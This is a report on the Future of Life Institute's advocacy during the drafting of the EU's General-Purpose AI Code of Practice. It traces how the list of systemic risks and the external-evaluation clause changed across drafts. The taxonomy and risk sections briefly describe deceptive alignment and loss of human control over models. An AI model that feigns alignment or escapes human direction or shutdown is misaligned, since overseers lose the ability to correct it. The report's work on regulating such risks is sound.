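# The Future of Life Institute and the systemic-risk rules in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

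## The Code of Practice and FLI's part in writing it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the European Union's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, and the European Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025 (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, concern every provider, meaning any company or body that develops such a model and places it on the EU market. The third, on safety and security, concerns only the few providers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

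The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, took part in drafting the Code. It pressed mainly for a full list of the risks that providers must assess and for outsiders to evaluate models before release.

### The rules behind the Code

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models began to apply on 2 August 2025. A GPAI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that other companies can build into their products. The large models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

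Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a page in its online edition of the Act, quotes the definition in full. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products other companies build on it. Harm to "society as a whole" could include almost anything, but the link to high-impact capabilities could exclude harms that a much weaker model might also cause.

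Article 51 applies the stricter rules to a model if tests and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes high-impact capabilities if a model's training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. A processor that performed a million billion of these steps every second would need about 317 years to reach the threshold, so developers train such models on thousands of processors at once. The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances.

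The European Commission's *Article 53* gives the official text of the duties that apply to every GPAI provider. The provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give information to companies that build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

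The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* lists four additional duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

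Article 55 does not name particular risks or specify who should run the evaluations. Under Article 56, the legal basis for the Code, codes of practice are expected to cover the "type and nature" of systemic risks, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* shows. FLI could therefore cite the Act in support of its demand for a full list. Its demand for outside evaluators had less support in the Act, since neither article mentions them.

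Providers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet the AI Act's duties either way. A provider that signs may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A provider that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. On its web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than the other routes offer. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, notes that Meta refused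 to sign at all.

Under the Code's stated objectives, which FLI reproduces in its *Code of Practice Explorer*, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. A harmonised standard will carry more legal weight, because following one creates a presumption of conformity. Article 56 allows the Commission to give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act. It also allowed the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025.

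### A year of drafting

The process began on 30 July 2024, when the European Commission opened a public consultation, announced in *Commission launches consultation on the Code of Practice for general-purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The AI Office later moved the deadline from 10 to 18 September. According to the Commission's *Industry, academia and civil society contribute to the work* (2024), the consultation drew almost 430 submissions, and almost 1,000 organisations and individuals applied to help draw up the Code.

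Drafting began with an online plenary on 30 September 2024. The participants split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with identifying and assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and governing it inside companies. The AI Office chose independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs, who wrote the drafts, and the other participants could comment on them.

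The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. In the opening statement of the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs gave participants until noon on 28 November to send written feedback through an online form. The March 2025 version of the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page dates the second draft to 19 December, the working group meetings on it to mid-January, and the third draft to 11 March 2025. Participants sent their last comments at the end of March. The chairs then worked on the final text in private, missed the Act's deadline of 2 May, and delivered the text about three weeks before the rules took effect. On 1 August the AI Office and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, published their assessment that the Code was adequate.

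A series of workshops that only providers could attend ran alongside these rounds. The first took place on 23 October 2024, before any draft existed. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) justified limiting attendance by saying that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. The chairs were to lead the discussion, drawing partly on the providers' consultation answers. Chatham House rules would apply, which let people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The AI Office promised to give all plenary participants high-level minutes.

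Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting with the German organisation LobbyControl in April 2025. Its report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, cites people involved in the process who said the minutes never reached other participants. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, made up nearly half of the reported list of invitees. About 350 other organisations had no access. In their own meetings, they mostly submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office would normally take the top ten. Civil society groups got one dedicated workshop, after the third draft. A participant from the free-expression group Article 19 recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

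The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that there had been no "structural favouring" and that all participants had been able to contribute on equal terms and by the same routes. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for one group. How far the workshops changed the text was harder to prove for the investigators, who are campaigners and relied partly on anonymous insiders. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as something of a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the AI Office to include civil society, and it had done so while giving providers direct access.

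Complaints about access later returned. In their opinion piece *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (30 June 2025), Nemitz and Oueslati accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access as the text neared completion.

The providers also had leverage because the code was voluntary and, as everyone in the process knew, would have been of little use if the main developers refused to sign it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory, "If they don't sign the Code, it's going to be a joke." Early in 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist announced that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation.

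### The Future of Life Institute

As a nonprofit, FLI was in the larger group that had no seat in the provider workshops. It is a US charity with an address in California. Its president is the physicist Max Tegmark and its executive director is Anthony Aguirre. In 2017 it organised a conference in Asilomar, California, which produced an early set of principles for AI governance. FLI describes its purpose on its *About us* page as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies", and lists beneficial AI and the regulation of autonomous weapons as its two priorities in Europe.

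Risto Uuk leads FLI's Brussels work as head of European policy and research. He is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and publishes both as a campaigner and as an academic. His fortnightly newsletter on the AI Act has more than 50,000 subscribers, according to FLI's *Risto Uuk* profile. FLI lobbies on the Act and also runs one of the handiest reference websites on it, with the full text, a tool for checking which rules apply to a company, and a browsable version of the Code.

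In *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), the Future of Life Institute wrote that the Act covers general-purpose AI "thanks in large part to the advocacy of FLI" and its civil society partners. The dates give this claim some support. FLI's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) made recommendations on specific articles of the draft law in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT launched. That October, FLI published an open letter in which ten civil society groups, including EDRi and Access Now, asked for providers of general-purpose systems to face obligations before their products reach the market, according to Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022).

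So FLI was early, but it is unclear whether its advocacy was decisive. FLI is the only source for the claim "in large part". Corporate Europe Observatory, a critic of the industry, credits ChatGPT with putting the regulation of general-purpose AI squarely on the political agenda.

### What FLI is on record as asking

Neither FLI's answer to the 2024 consultation nor any FLI comments on the three drafts appear to be online. FLI's project page on the law, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, lists six papers, none about the Code. This is weak evidence that FLI published nothing on the Code, because the list also omits papers that FLI certainly published, such as the one from May 2022. FLI may well have sent detailed comments that were never made public.

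The procedure did not make such comments public. The AI Office planned to publish only aggregated results of the consultation and not to quote respondents, according to the consultation form in COMMUNIA's *Multi-stakeholder consultation future-proof AI Act* (2024). Participants gave feedback on the drafts through forms and surveys. Some organisations put their own texts online anyway. CDT Europe (2024), a digital rights group, published its comments on the first draft, and the Center for Data Innovation published its *Submission to the Multi-stakeholder Consultation ‘Future-Proof AI Act’* (2024).

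FLI's demands are therefore known from other documents. The most direct is an entry in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of organisations that lobby it and the federal government. In June 2024 FLI declared there, in *EU-KI-Gesetz* (2024), that it wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose models. By 30 June 2025, ten days before the final Code appeared, it had narrowed this to a single request. FLI wrote in *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025) ("changes to the code of practice for AI models") that the Code should require testing by qualified and independent third parties. The one-sentence request does not specify when the testing should happen or who would count as qualified.

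FLI had already included a section on third-party assessment in its 2023 paper on the final negotiations over the Act (Future of Life Institute, 2023). The register entry doesn't mention a list of risks. The evidence for that demand comes from work FLI's staff wrote under their own names: a paper proposing a taxonomy of systemic risks, and a July 2025 article by Uuk and his colleague Laura Caroli. It can be hard to separate the institute's positions from its employees' scholarship, and FLI has at times blurred the two. For example, its summit recommendations counted a survey of experts on ways to reduce systemic risk, which Uuk co-wrote, among FLI's own "latest work".

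### The Paris recommendations

Those recommendations, dated 6 February 2025, are the fullest public statement of what FLI as an organisation wanted from the Code during the drafting. FLI addressed them to President Emmanuel Macron, who was to host the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The second draft of the Code had come out seven weeks earlier, and the third followed a month later.

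FLI first asked that the Code incorporate the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies had made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It also wanted the Code to incorporate the OECD's work on risk thresholds. It argued that companies should not face one set of safety expectations in Europe and another elsewhere. The request was modest, since the companies had already accepted the Seoul commitments and Article 56 already required the AI Office to take account of international approaches. The final Code does require a written safety framework from each signatory whose model carries systemic risk, much like the one expected of participants in the Seoul process, but it is hard to credit FLI with that result when the existing commitments and Article 56 also favored it.

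FLI also asked the AI Office to adapt the Code to the latest scientific evidence presented at the summit. It had in mind an existing channel through Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whom the Commission had appointed as one of the Code's drafters. Bengio led the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence, which came out in January with the backing of 30 countries.

Its third request was for the summit to encourage companies to take part in the Code and support it. Meta and Google were both wavering, so this was a practical concern. It was also awkward for an organisation that wanted a stricter text, because each new requirement gave a reluctant provider another reason not to sign.

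In the recommendations, FLI did not ask for a complete list of risks in the Code. It did urge the French hosts to persuade leading companies to commit to independent third-party verification. Less than five months later, in the German register, FLI called for the Code itself to make outside testing compulsory.

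## Which systemic risks providers must assess

A code of practice can name risks that every provider must assess, name risks that a provider should consider and let it decide whether they apply to its model, or use a list as the starting point for the provider's own search for risks. Every version of the Code did some of each, and the dispute was over which risks belonged in which category. This mattered because every signatory with a systemic-risk model has to test for and document a required risk, while a risk it need only consider may lead to no work.

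FLI wanted a full list. The best guide to what that might contain is a research paper led by FLI's Risto Uuk.

### The taxonomy paper

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) collects the large-scale risks from AI that academics had written about. It is dated 22 November 2024, eight days after the Code's first draft came out. Uuk is the only one of its eight authors to list FLI as an affiliation, and the others include researchers at Google Research, the Alan Turing Institute, MIT and Utrecht University, so the paper can't be read as an FLI position.

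The team tried two sets of search terms on three academic databases and kept the set that produced more relevant results. It paired "artificial intelligence" and similar terms with phrases such as "systemic risk", "structural harm" and "existential risk". The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112. They checked those thoroughly and kept 86, dropping documents that, for example, did not discuss risks or were not about AI.

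The team used these to derive 13 categories of risk: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. "Governance" is the risk that AI changes too fast for anyone to regulate it well, and "harms to non-humans" covers both animals and any future AI that could suffer.

The paper also lists 50 sources of risk, meaning factors that contribute to a harm. Some are properties of a model or its training, such as biased training data or deceptive alignment, where a model appears to share human goals during development and then behaves dangerously in use. Others lie in how people use AI, such as automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output without checking it. A third group, which includes geopolitical competition and winner-take-all markets, is largely beyond any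 single provider's control, which limits the list's usefulness as a checklist for companies.

Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they searched few databases, that many of the documents had not been peer reviewed, and that they chose their search terms after a brief, unstructured look at the literature. One of the eight papers in that initial look was by Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director. Screening involved judgement, and the categories came from a rapid review, with a more thorough one still under way. They also did not assess whether any of the risks was plausible, so a category's inclusion shows only that academics discussed the risk, not how likely it is.

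The paper notes that the AI Act envisages a taxonomy of systemic risks and presents itself as a contribution to that work. This is the only documented link between the paper and the Code. FLI's submissions are not public, so it is unknown whether FLI sent the paper to the drafters.

### Four versions of the list

The first draft, which the European Commission published in November 2024, named six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic. They were cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control over autonomous models; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories "may identify further systemic risks", and the draft suggested major accidents, privacy and the environment among others. The drafters left open what to do about child sexual abuse material and intimate images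 made without consent.

The second draft, from December, cut the list from six risks to five by folding automated AI research into loss of control. Signatories would "commit to treating the following as systemic risks", and discrimination was still among them. The first draft had said that signatories "may" consider other risks, but they would now "commit to considering" a second list, which included privacy, abuse imagery, economic stability and non-human welfare.

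In March 2025, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) removed discrimination from the list of risks that providers had to assess. It kept four risks that signatories "shall select for further assessment": cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An appendix listed other risks "for potential consideration". A provider had to select one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The drafters said they had "sharpened" the list to fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. They called the risks they had removed serious, but thought that other parts of the Act and other EU laws dealt with them better.

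Discrimination was the only risk to lose its place on the list of risks providers must assess, so the common criticism that the change made fundamental rights optional is a little too simple. Privacy and abuse imagery were never on that list, but the commitment to consider them became a suggestion to consider them "as appropriate".

The final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, keeps the same four and calls them specified systemic risks. Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess them:

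- CBRN: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier for malicious actors to design or acquire.
- Loss of control: humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including through automated discovery of vulnerabilities.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

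For all other risks, the final text replaces the optional list with a procedure. The provider first lists the systemic risks that could stem from its model. It works from five broad types, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. An appendix gives examples that signatories "will draw upon when compiling the list of risks". The provider must also consider past incidents, what it knows about similar models, and relevant information from the AI Office.

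The provider then analyses the nature and sources of each risk. The appendices list 37 possible sources, including discriminatory bias. Another, added after the third draft, is capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". Finally, the provider decides which risks on its list meet the Act's definition of systemic risk, including the condition that they be specific to high-impact capabilities. For each risk that qualifies, the provider must develop scenarios, run model evaluations, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable, as it must for the four specified risks.

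The table compares Uuk and colleagues' 13 categories with this text. The matches are approximate because the two documents use different labels. "To be considered" means the provider must take the risk into account when compiling its list, but need not assess it further unless it finds the risk to be systemic.

| Category in the taxonomy paper | Closest match in the final Code | Status |
|---|---|---|
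| Control | Loss of control | Required |
| Democracy | Democratic processes | To be considered; required where it involves harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination | Non-discrimination | To be considered |
| Economy | Economic security | To be considered |
| Environment | The environment | To be considered |
| Fundamental rights | One of the five broad types, with privacy and free expression as examples | To be considered |
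| Governance | None | Absent |
| Harms to non-humans | Non-human welfare | To be considered |
| Information | False, hateful or radicalising content | To be considered; required where it involves harmful manipulation |
| Irreversible change | None as a risk; irreversibility is a characteristic to weigh | Absent |
| Power | Concentration of power | To be considered |
| Security | Cyber offence; public security | Required for cyber offence; otherwise to be considered |
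| Warfare | CBRN | Required for CBRN |

The two omissions are easy to defend. A company can't realistically test its model for the failure of governments to regulate AI, and "irreversible change" describes the severity of an outcome more than its cause.

### A model that discriminates

Suppose a company builds hiring software on a large language model and sells it to thousands of employers. The model marks down applicants who write in a minority dialect, so the same people lose out at one employer after another.

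The first draft required the model's provider to treat this as a systemic risk. The provider would have had to work out how the model could cause the harm and how likely that was, choose warning indicators, and sort the causes into tiers of severity. At least one tier had to mark a level of risk that would be intolerable without safeguards.

The second draft fitted the case even better because it expressly covered discriminatory patterns that pass from a model into many downstream products. However, it covered only illegal discrimination and excluded intentional misuse, so it would not have applied to an employer who set out to exclude a group.

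Under the third draft, the provider would have asked whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable and then whether it was specific to high-impact capabilities. Much weaker models can discriminate too, so the provider could have answered no to the second question and done nothing more about discrimination under the Code.

The final Code requires the provider to do more before it decides whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. The provider must consider non-discrimination when it compiles its list, look at incidents and research, and consider discriminatory bias as a possible source of risk. If it concludes that the risk is not specific to those capabilities, it can still leave it out of the full assessment, although it must report its risk-assessment process to the AI Office. Otherwise, it must assess the risk as thoroughly as it would the risk of a cyberattack.

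Much therefore depends on what "specific" means. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cited research finding that larger models can be more prejudiced against African-American English, even as they get better at understanding it. This is good evidence that bias need not fade as models improve. It is less clear that this makes the risk "specific" to the most advanced models, because a risk that grows with capability can also exist in weaker models. The Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble) help the rights groups' case, since they list harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified, alongside CBRN and cyber offence.

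### The dispute over the third draft

The rights groups mainly feared that providers would ignore the optional risks. CDT went further and argued that the third draft "actively dissuades providers from assessing them". A provider had to define a level it would never accept for each of the four selected risks. Adding a fifth risk meant more work and another such limit, while a company lost nothing by leaving it out.

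That spring, 16 organisations and individuals wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they asked her to put fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images back among the systemic risks the Code recognised. They pointed out that outside assessors would look only at risks the provider had selected. They also rejected the argument that the Code should follow companies' existing safety frameworks. They found that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited set out to address human rights and child abuse material in a meaningful way.

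FLI did not sign the letter. Its name is missing from both the version on CDT's website and the copy published by the children's rights group 5Rights. Besides rights groups, the signatories included Pour Demain and The Future Society, which work on AI governance more broadly. FLI's absence doesn't show that it disagreed, but the best-known public demand for a longer list came from others.

Some of the Act's negotiators shared the signatories' concern. Representatives of the Parliament and of the Spanish Council presidency had written to Virkkunen on 25 March. According to the civil society letter, they rejected the third draft's narrow reading of systemic risk.

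The drafters also argued that existing laws already covered the risks they removed. CDT reviewed these laws and found gaps in each. The Act's own rules on fundamental rights mostly apply to AI systems, meaning finished products, and many products built on a general-purpose model fall outside the high-risk categories that trigger those rules. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act contains no duty to assess fundamental rights. CDT was careless in writing that the third draft omitted environmental risk, which is in the optional list, but its legal argument is strong. In the hiring example, the software company might have duties under the Act, but it could do little about a bias that came with the model.

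Industry complained that the Code asked model providers to assess things they could not observe. Whether a hiring tool discriminates depends partly on the employer's instructions and on who applies, and the provider knows neither. *Civil society's urgent warning* lists a version of this argument among the explanations given for the third draft. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German lobby register, objected more broadly that parts of the draft went beyond the Act and would use up "finite risk management resources".

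Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied by comparing models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of certifying every vehicle separately. The comparison works for faults that carry over from the model into products built on it, like the dialect bias, and less well for harms that arise only in a particular setting. The second draft had already taken a sensible middle position, accepting that in some cases a model provider might be able to assess a risk but not reduce it.

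Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, criticized the list for a different reason. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, it warned that heavy effort on some of the listed categories would leave too few resources for risks "more grounded in recent evidence". In its comments on the third draft, it similarly argued that companies should focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict technology years ahead.

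The final Code relies on the precautionary principle, which its recitals apply particularly to risks that science cannot yet fully assess. This is a reasonable ground for including loss of control, but it does not justify leaving out discrimination, for which the evidence was already good. Hugging Face and the rights groups were closer on this point than they might seem. The civil society letter quoted the International AI Safety Report, which listed biased outputs, privacy violations and abuse imagery among harms that were already well established. Hugging Face's objection also rested on the evidence at the time, and evidence about what AI models can do goes out of date quickly.

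### How far the demand was met

Eleven of the 13 categories in Uuk's paper appear in the final text in some form, but the four specified risks that providers must assess fully or partly cover only five of the 13. FLI therefore got most of what it wanted if its aim was a list that left nothing important out, but much less if it wanted providers to have to assess everything on the list.

How much FLI contributed to this is unclear. Two of the paper's less common categories appeared in later versions of the Code. Non-human welfare was in the second draft, four weeks after the date on the paper, and concentration of power was in the final text. The timing is consistent with FLI's influence, but the drafters received 354 responses to the first draft alone, and any of them could have suggested the same categories.

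Harmful manipulation, one of the specified risks, was one of the two main subjects at the third meeting of the signatories' taskforce with the Commission, according to Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks*.

Whether providers must assess the other risks depends largely on how strictly the Commission reads "specific to high-impact capabilities". In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter urged the Commission to declare that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Under that strict reading, the provider in the hiring example would have a good case for leaving discrimination out.

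## Who evaluates a model before release

FLI's other main demand concerned who tests a model for these risks. Four kinds of check are easy to confuse. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus.

- Internal evaluation: the company's own staff question the model and score its answers.
- Independent external evaluation: qualified people who do not depend on the company run their own tests on the model.
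- External review of the testing procedure: outsiders check how the staff ran their tests, for example whether they tried hard enough to get a dangerous answer.
- Testing by the AI Office: the regulator gets access to the model and examines it.

Every version of the Code required internal evaluation, and FLI wanted independent external evaluation as well. The AI Office could not at first do the external evaluation itself because, according to FLI's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to demand access to models would only begin on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect.

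### What FLI asked for in 2023

In July 2023, long before anyone drafted the Code, *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) called for third-party conformity assessments of general-purpose AI. A conformity assessment is the check that a regulated product must pass before sale in the EU. The EU institutions were then negotiating the final AI Act, and the Council's version relied on providers' internal controls. FLI wanted a notified body, an organisation that a member state approves to check products, to examine each provider's quality management and technical documentation.

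The paper also recommended auditing the systems themselves for dangerous capabilities, possible use as weapons and risks to society. Accredited auditors "should sign off on mandatory certification" before deployment, so an auditor could have stopped a release by withholding the certificate. FLI's 2025 request in the German lobby register was milder and did not mention certificates.

### What experts thought of outside audits

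FLI staff also helped produce evidence for outside testing. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures that providers could take. It is dated 14 November 2024, the day the Code's first draft came out. Three of its six authors worked at FLI. A fourth author, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, was a vice-chair of the group drafting the Code's transparency and copyright rules, though a note in the paper describes the two roles as entirely unrelated.

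The team collected possible measures from the literature, had 15 people at a conference in California rate an early list of 37, and settled on 27. The experts then rated how strongly they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and harmful bias and discrimination. They could also mark a measure as not technically feasible.

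Depending on the risk, between 62% and 87% of survey respondents agreed that third-party audits before release would reduce it, and 98% thought such audits feasible. Similar shares, 63–83%, agreed that external review of a company's testing procedure would reduce the risks. Audits were among the three strongest measures in the survey, together with incident reporting and risk assessments before release.

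These figures measure opinion, and nobody checked whether audits had caught anything. Only six respondents (7.9%) came from industry. The survey assumed that each measure would be required by law, carried out well by companies and overseen by competent regulators, which set aside most of the practical problems debated during the Code's drafting. The feasibility figure is less impressive than it looks, because at least 91% of the experts called every one of the 27 measures feasible. Risk assessments before release, which a provider could largely do itself, scored 70–86%, so the results don't show that experts preferred outside testing to good internal testing. The survey also had no category for loss of control, one of the Code's four specified risks.

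### The clause in the drafts and the final text

| Version | Operative words | When a provider could do without outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Signatories will ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | No explicit exemption, but the broader commitment applied only "as appropriate" |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "commit to having qualified external assessors conduct relevant parts of risk assessment" | If it had enough expertise and could show that the model added no risk beyond those on the EU market, or if a good-faith search found nobody |
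| Third draft, March 2025 | "undertaken by independent external assessors, for all systemic risks identified" | Until 2 November 2025; if the model was similarly safe to another or safely derived from one; or if best efforts found nobody |
| Final Code, July 2025 | "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | If the model is similarly safe or safer, or if an early search finds nobody |

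The Decoder's news report *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* singled out the first draft's clause as a new feature that the AI Act did not provide for. The drafters had not decided what "sufficient" meant in the clause, though its wording sounded strict. They asked participants when outside assessment would be unnecessary or even counterproductive, and who could do it while the industry was still immature.

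Some respondents wanted stricter requirements, and others wanted outside assessment to be entirely voluntary. As a compromise, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required outside assessment only if a provider could not show that its model posed no more risk than those already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because the test depended on sensitive national security information. This requirement was looser than the first draft's, but it was the first version clear enough for a provider to apply.

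The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required outside assessment of every identified systemic risk unless an exemption applied, but its logic was close to the second draft's. Under both drafts, a provider with enough expertise could avoid outside assessment by showing that its model was no riskier than an existing one. The third draft required stronger proof. The provider needed good visibility into the model it used for comparison, and its own model could have no higher benchmark scores and no additional capabilities. A provider that found no assessor also had to treat the missing assessment as a source of uncertainty when judging the risk, whereas the second draft had required only an explanation.

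The third draft was looser on other points. It no longer required providers to use outside assessors simply because they lacked expertise, it gave them until November to find assessors, and it let them reject any who would not protect trade secrets. The duty therefore loosened in the second draft and tightened in the third, but the tightening was smaller than it appears from the wording.

The list of commitments at the front of the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempted any model that "can be deemed sufficiently safe" from outside testing. This could be misread as letting a provider skip the outside test by passing its own. The detailed measure ruled this out by requiring a comparison with another model.

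The final text kept this structure but narrowed the role of outsiders. Under the third draft they would have carried out "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", but under the final text they carry out only the evaluations. They test what a model can do but need not estimate how likely a harm is or decide whether the risk is acceptable. The final text also dropped the grace period and relaxed the comparison between models, so a provider may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.

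### How the final rule works

The rule on outside testing is in Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). It applies to each systemic risk separately, so a model may need outside testing for cyber offence but not for harmful manipulation.

The provider first checks whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know it well, which the Code assumes if the provider built it. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

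- The provider foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference between the two models could be expected to increase the risk materially.

A model from before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it.

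If the new model fails the comparison, the provider has to look for evaluators. They need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information. They must also be independent of the provider in their finances, operations and management. The definition does not make clear whether being paid for the evaluation counts as financial dependence. FLI returned to evaluators' independence in proposals of April 2026. If the provider searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still cannot appoint anyone qualified, it may go ahead with internal tests alone. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

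Evaluators must receive enough access, information, computing power and time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for evaluating most risks. Access may include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing that version can reveal dangerous capabilities that refusals would hide but a determined user might later uncover.

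The provider still decides whether to release the model. In its report to the AI Office, it must explain whether and how the outside evaluations informed that decision, include any available reports from the evaluators, and justify its choice of evaluator. If it used no outside evaluator, it must show which exemption applied. The report is normally due by the day of release, under rules that the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the report up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime. The interim report need not include the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may not see them until the model is in public use.

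A hypothetical company has a new frontier model that can break into systems its previous model could not. The comparison between the two models therefore fails for cyber offence, and in this example it also fails for the other three specified risks. The company opens a public call during training and finds qualified evaluators for cyber offence, CBRN and manipulation, but none for loss of control. The cyber evaluators report that the model's safeguards are easy to bypass. The company can strengthen the safeguards and test again, or argue in its report that the risk is acceptable anyway, which the evaluators have no power to stop. For loss of control, the company relies on its own tests and should leave a wider safety margin.

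Suppose the same company updates a model it released in May 2025, shortening its answers and fixing mistakes in a few languages. The benchmark scores don't rise, and the company knows of no difference that would add to the risk. It therefore needs no outside evaluators, though it must justify the exemption to the AI Office. If the update also let the model operate a computer, the exemption probably wouldn't apply even with identical scores, because the model could cause harm in new ways.

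If each exempted version could serve as the reference for the next, small gains could add up over a long series of updates without any outsider testing the model. A reference model released after July 2025 must have gone through the full risk assessment, but it is unclear whether a model released under the exemption meets that requirement.

### Should outside testing be mandatory?

A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, and bad test results make that harder. This incentive is a good reason to require an outside check, although it doesn't show that any provider has distorted its results. Brakel and Uuk argued that trusting companies to police themselves would not sufficiently protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Evaluators have incentives too, and under the Code the provider chooses them. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote the chapter assumed that it would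 apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's website. An evaluator that upset one provider could therefore lose a noticeable share of its market.

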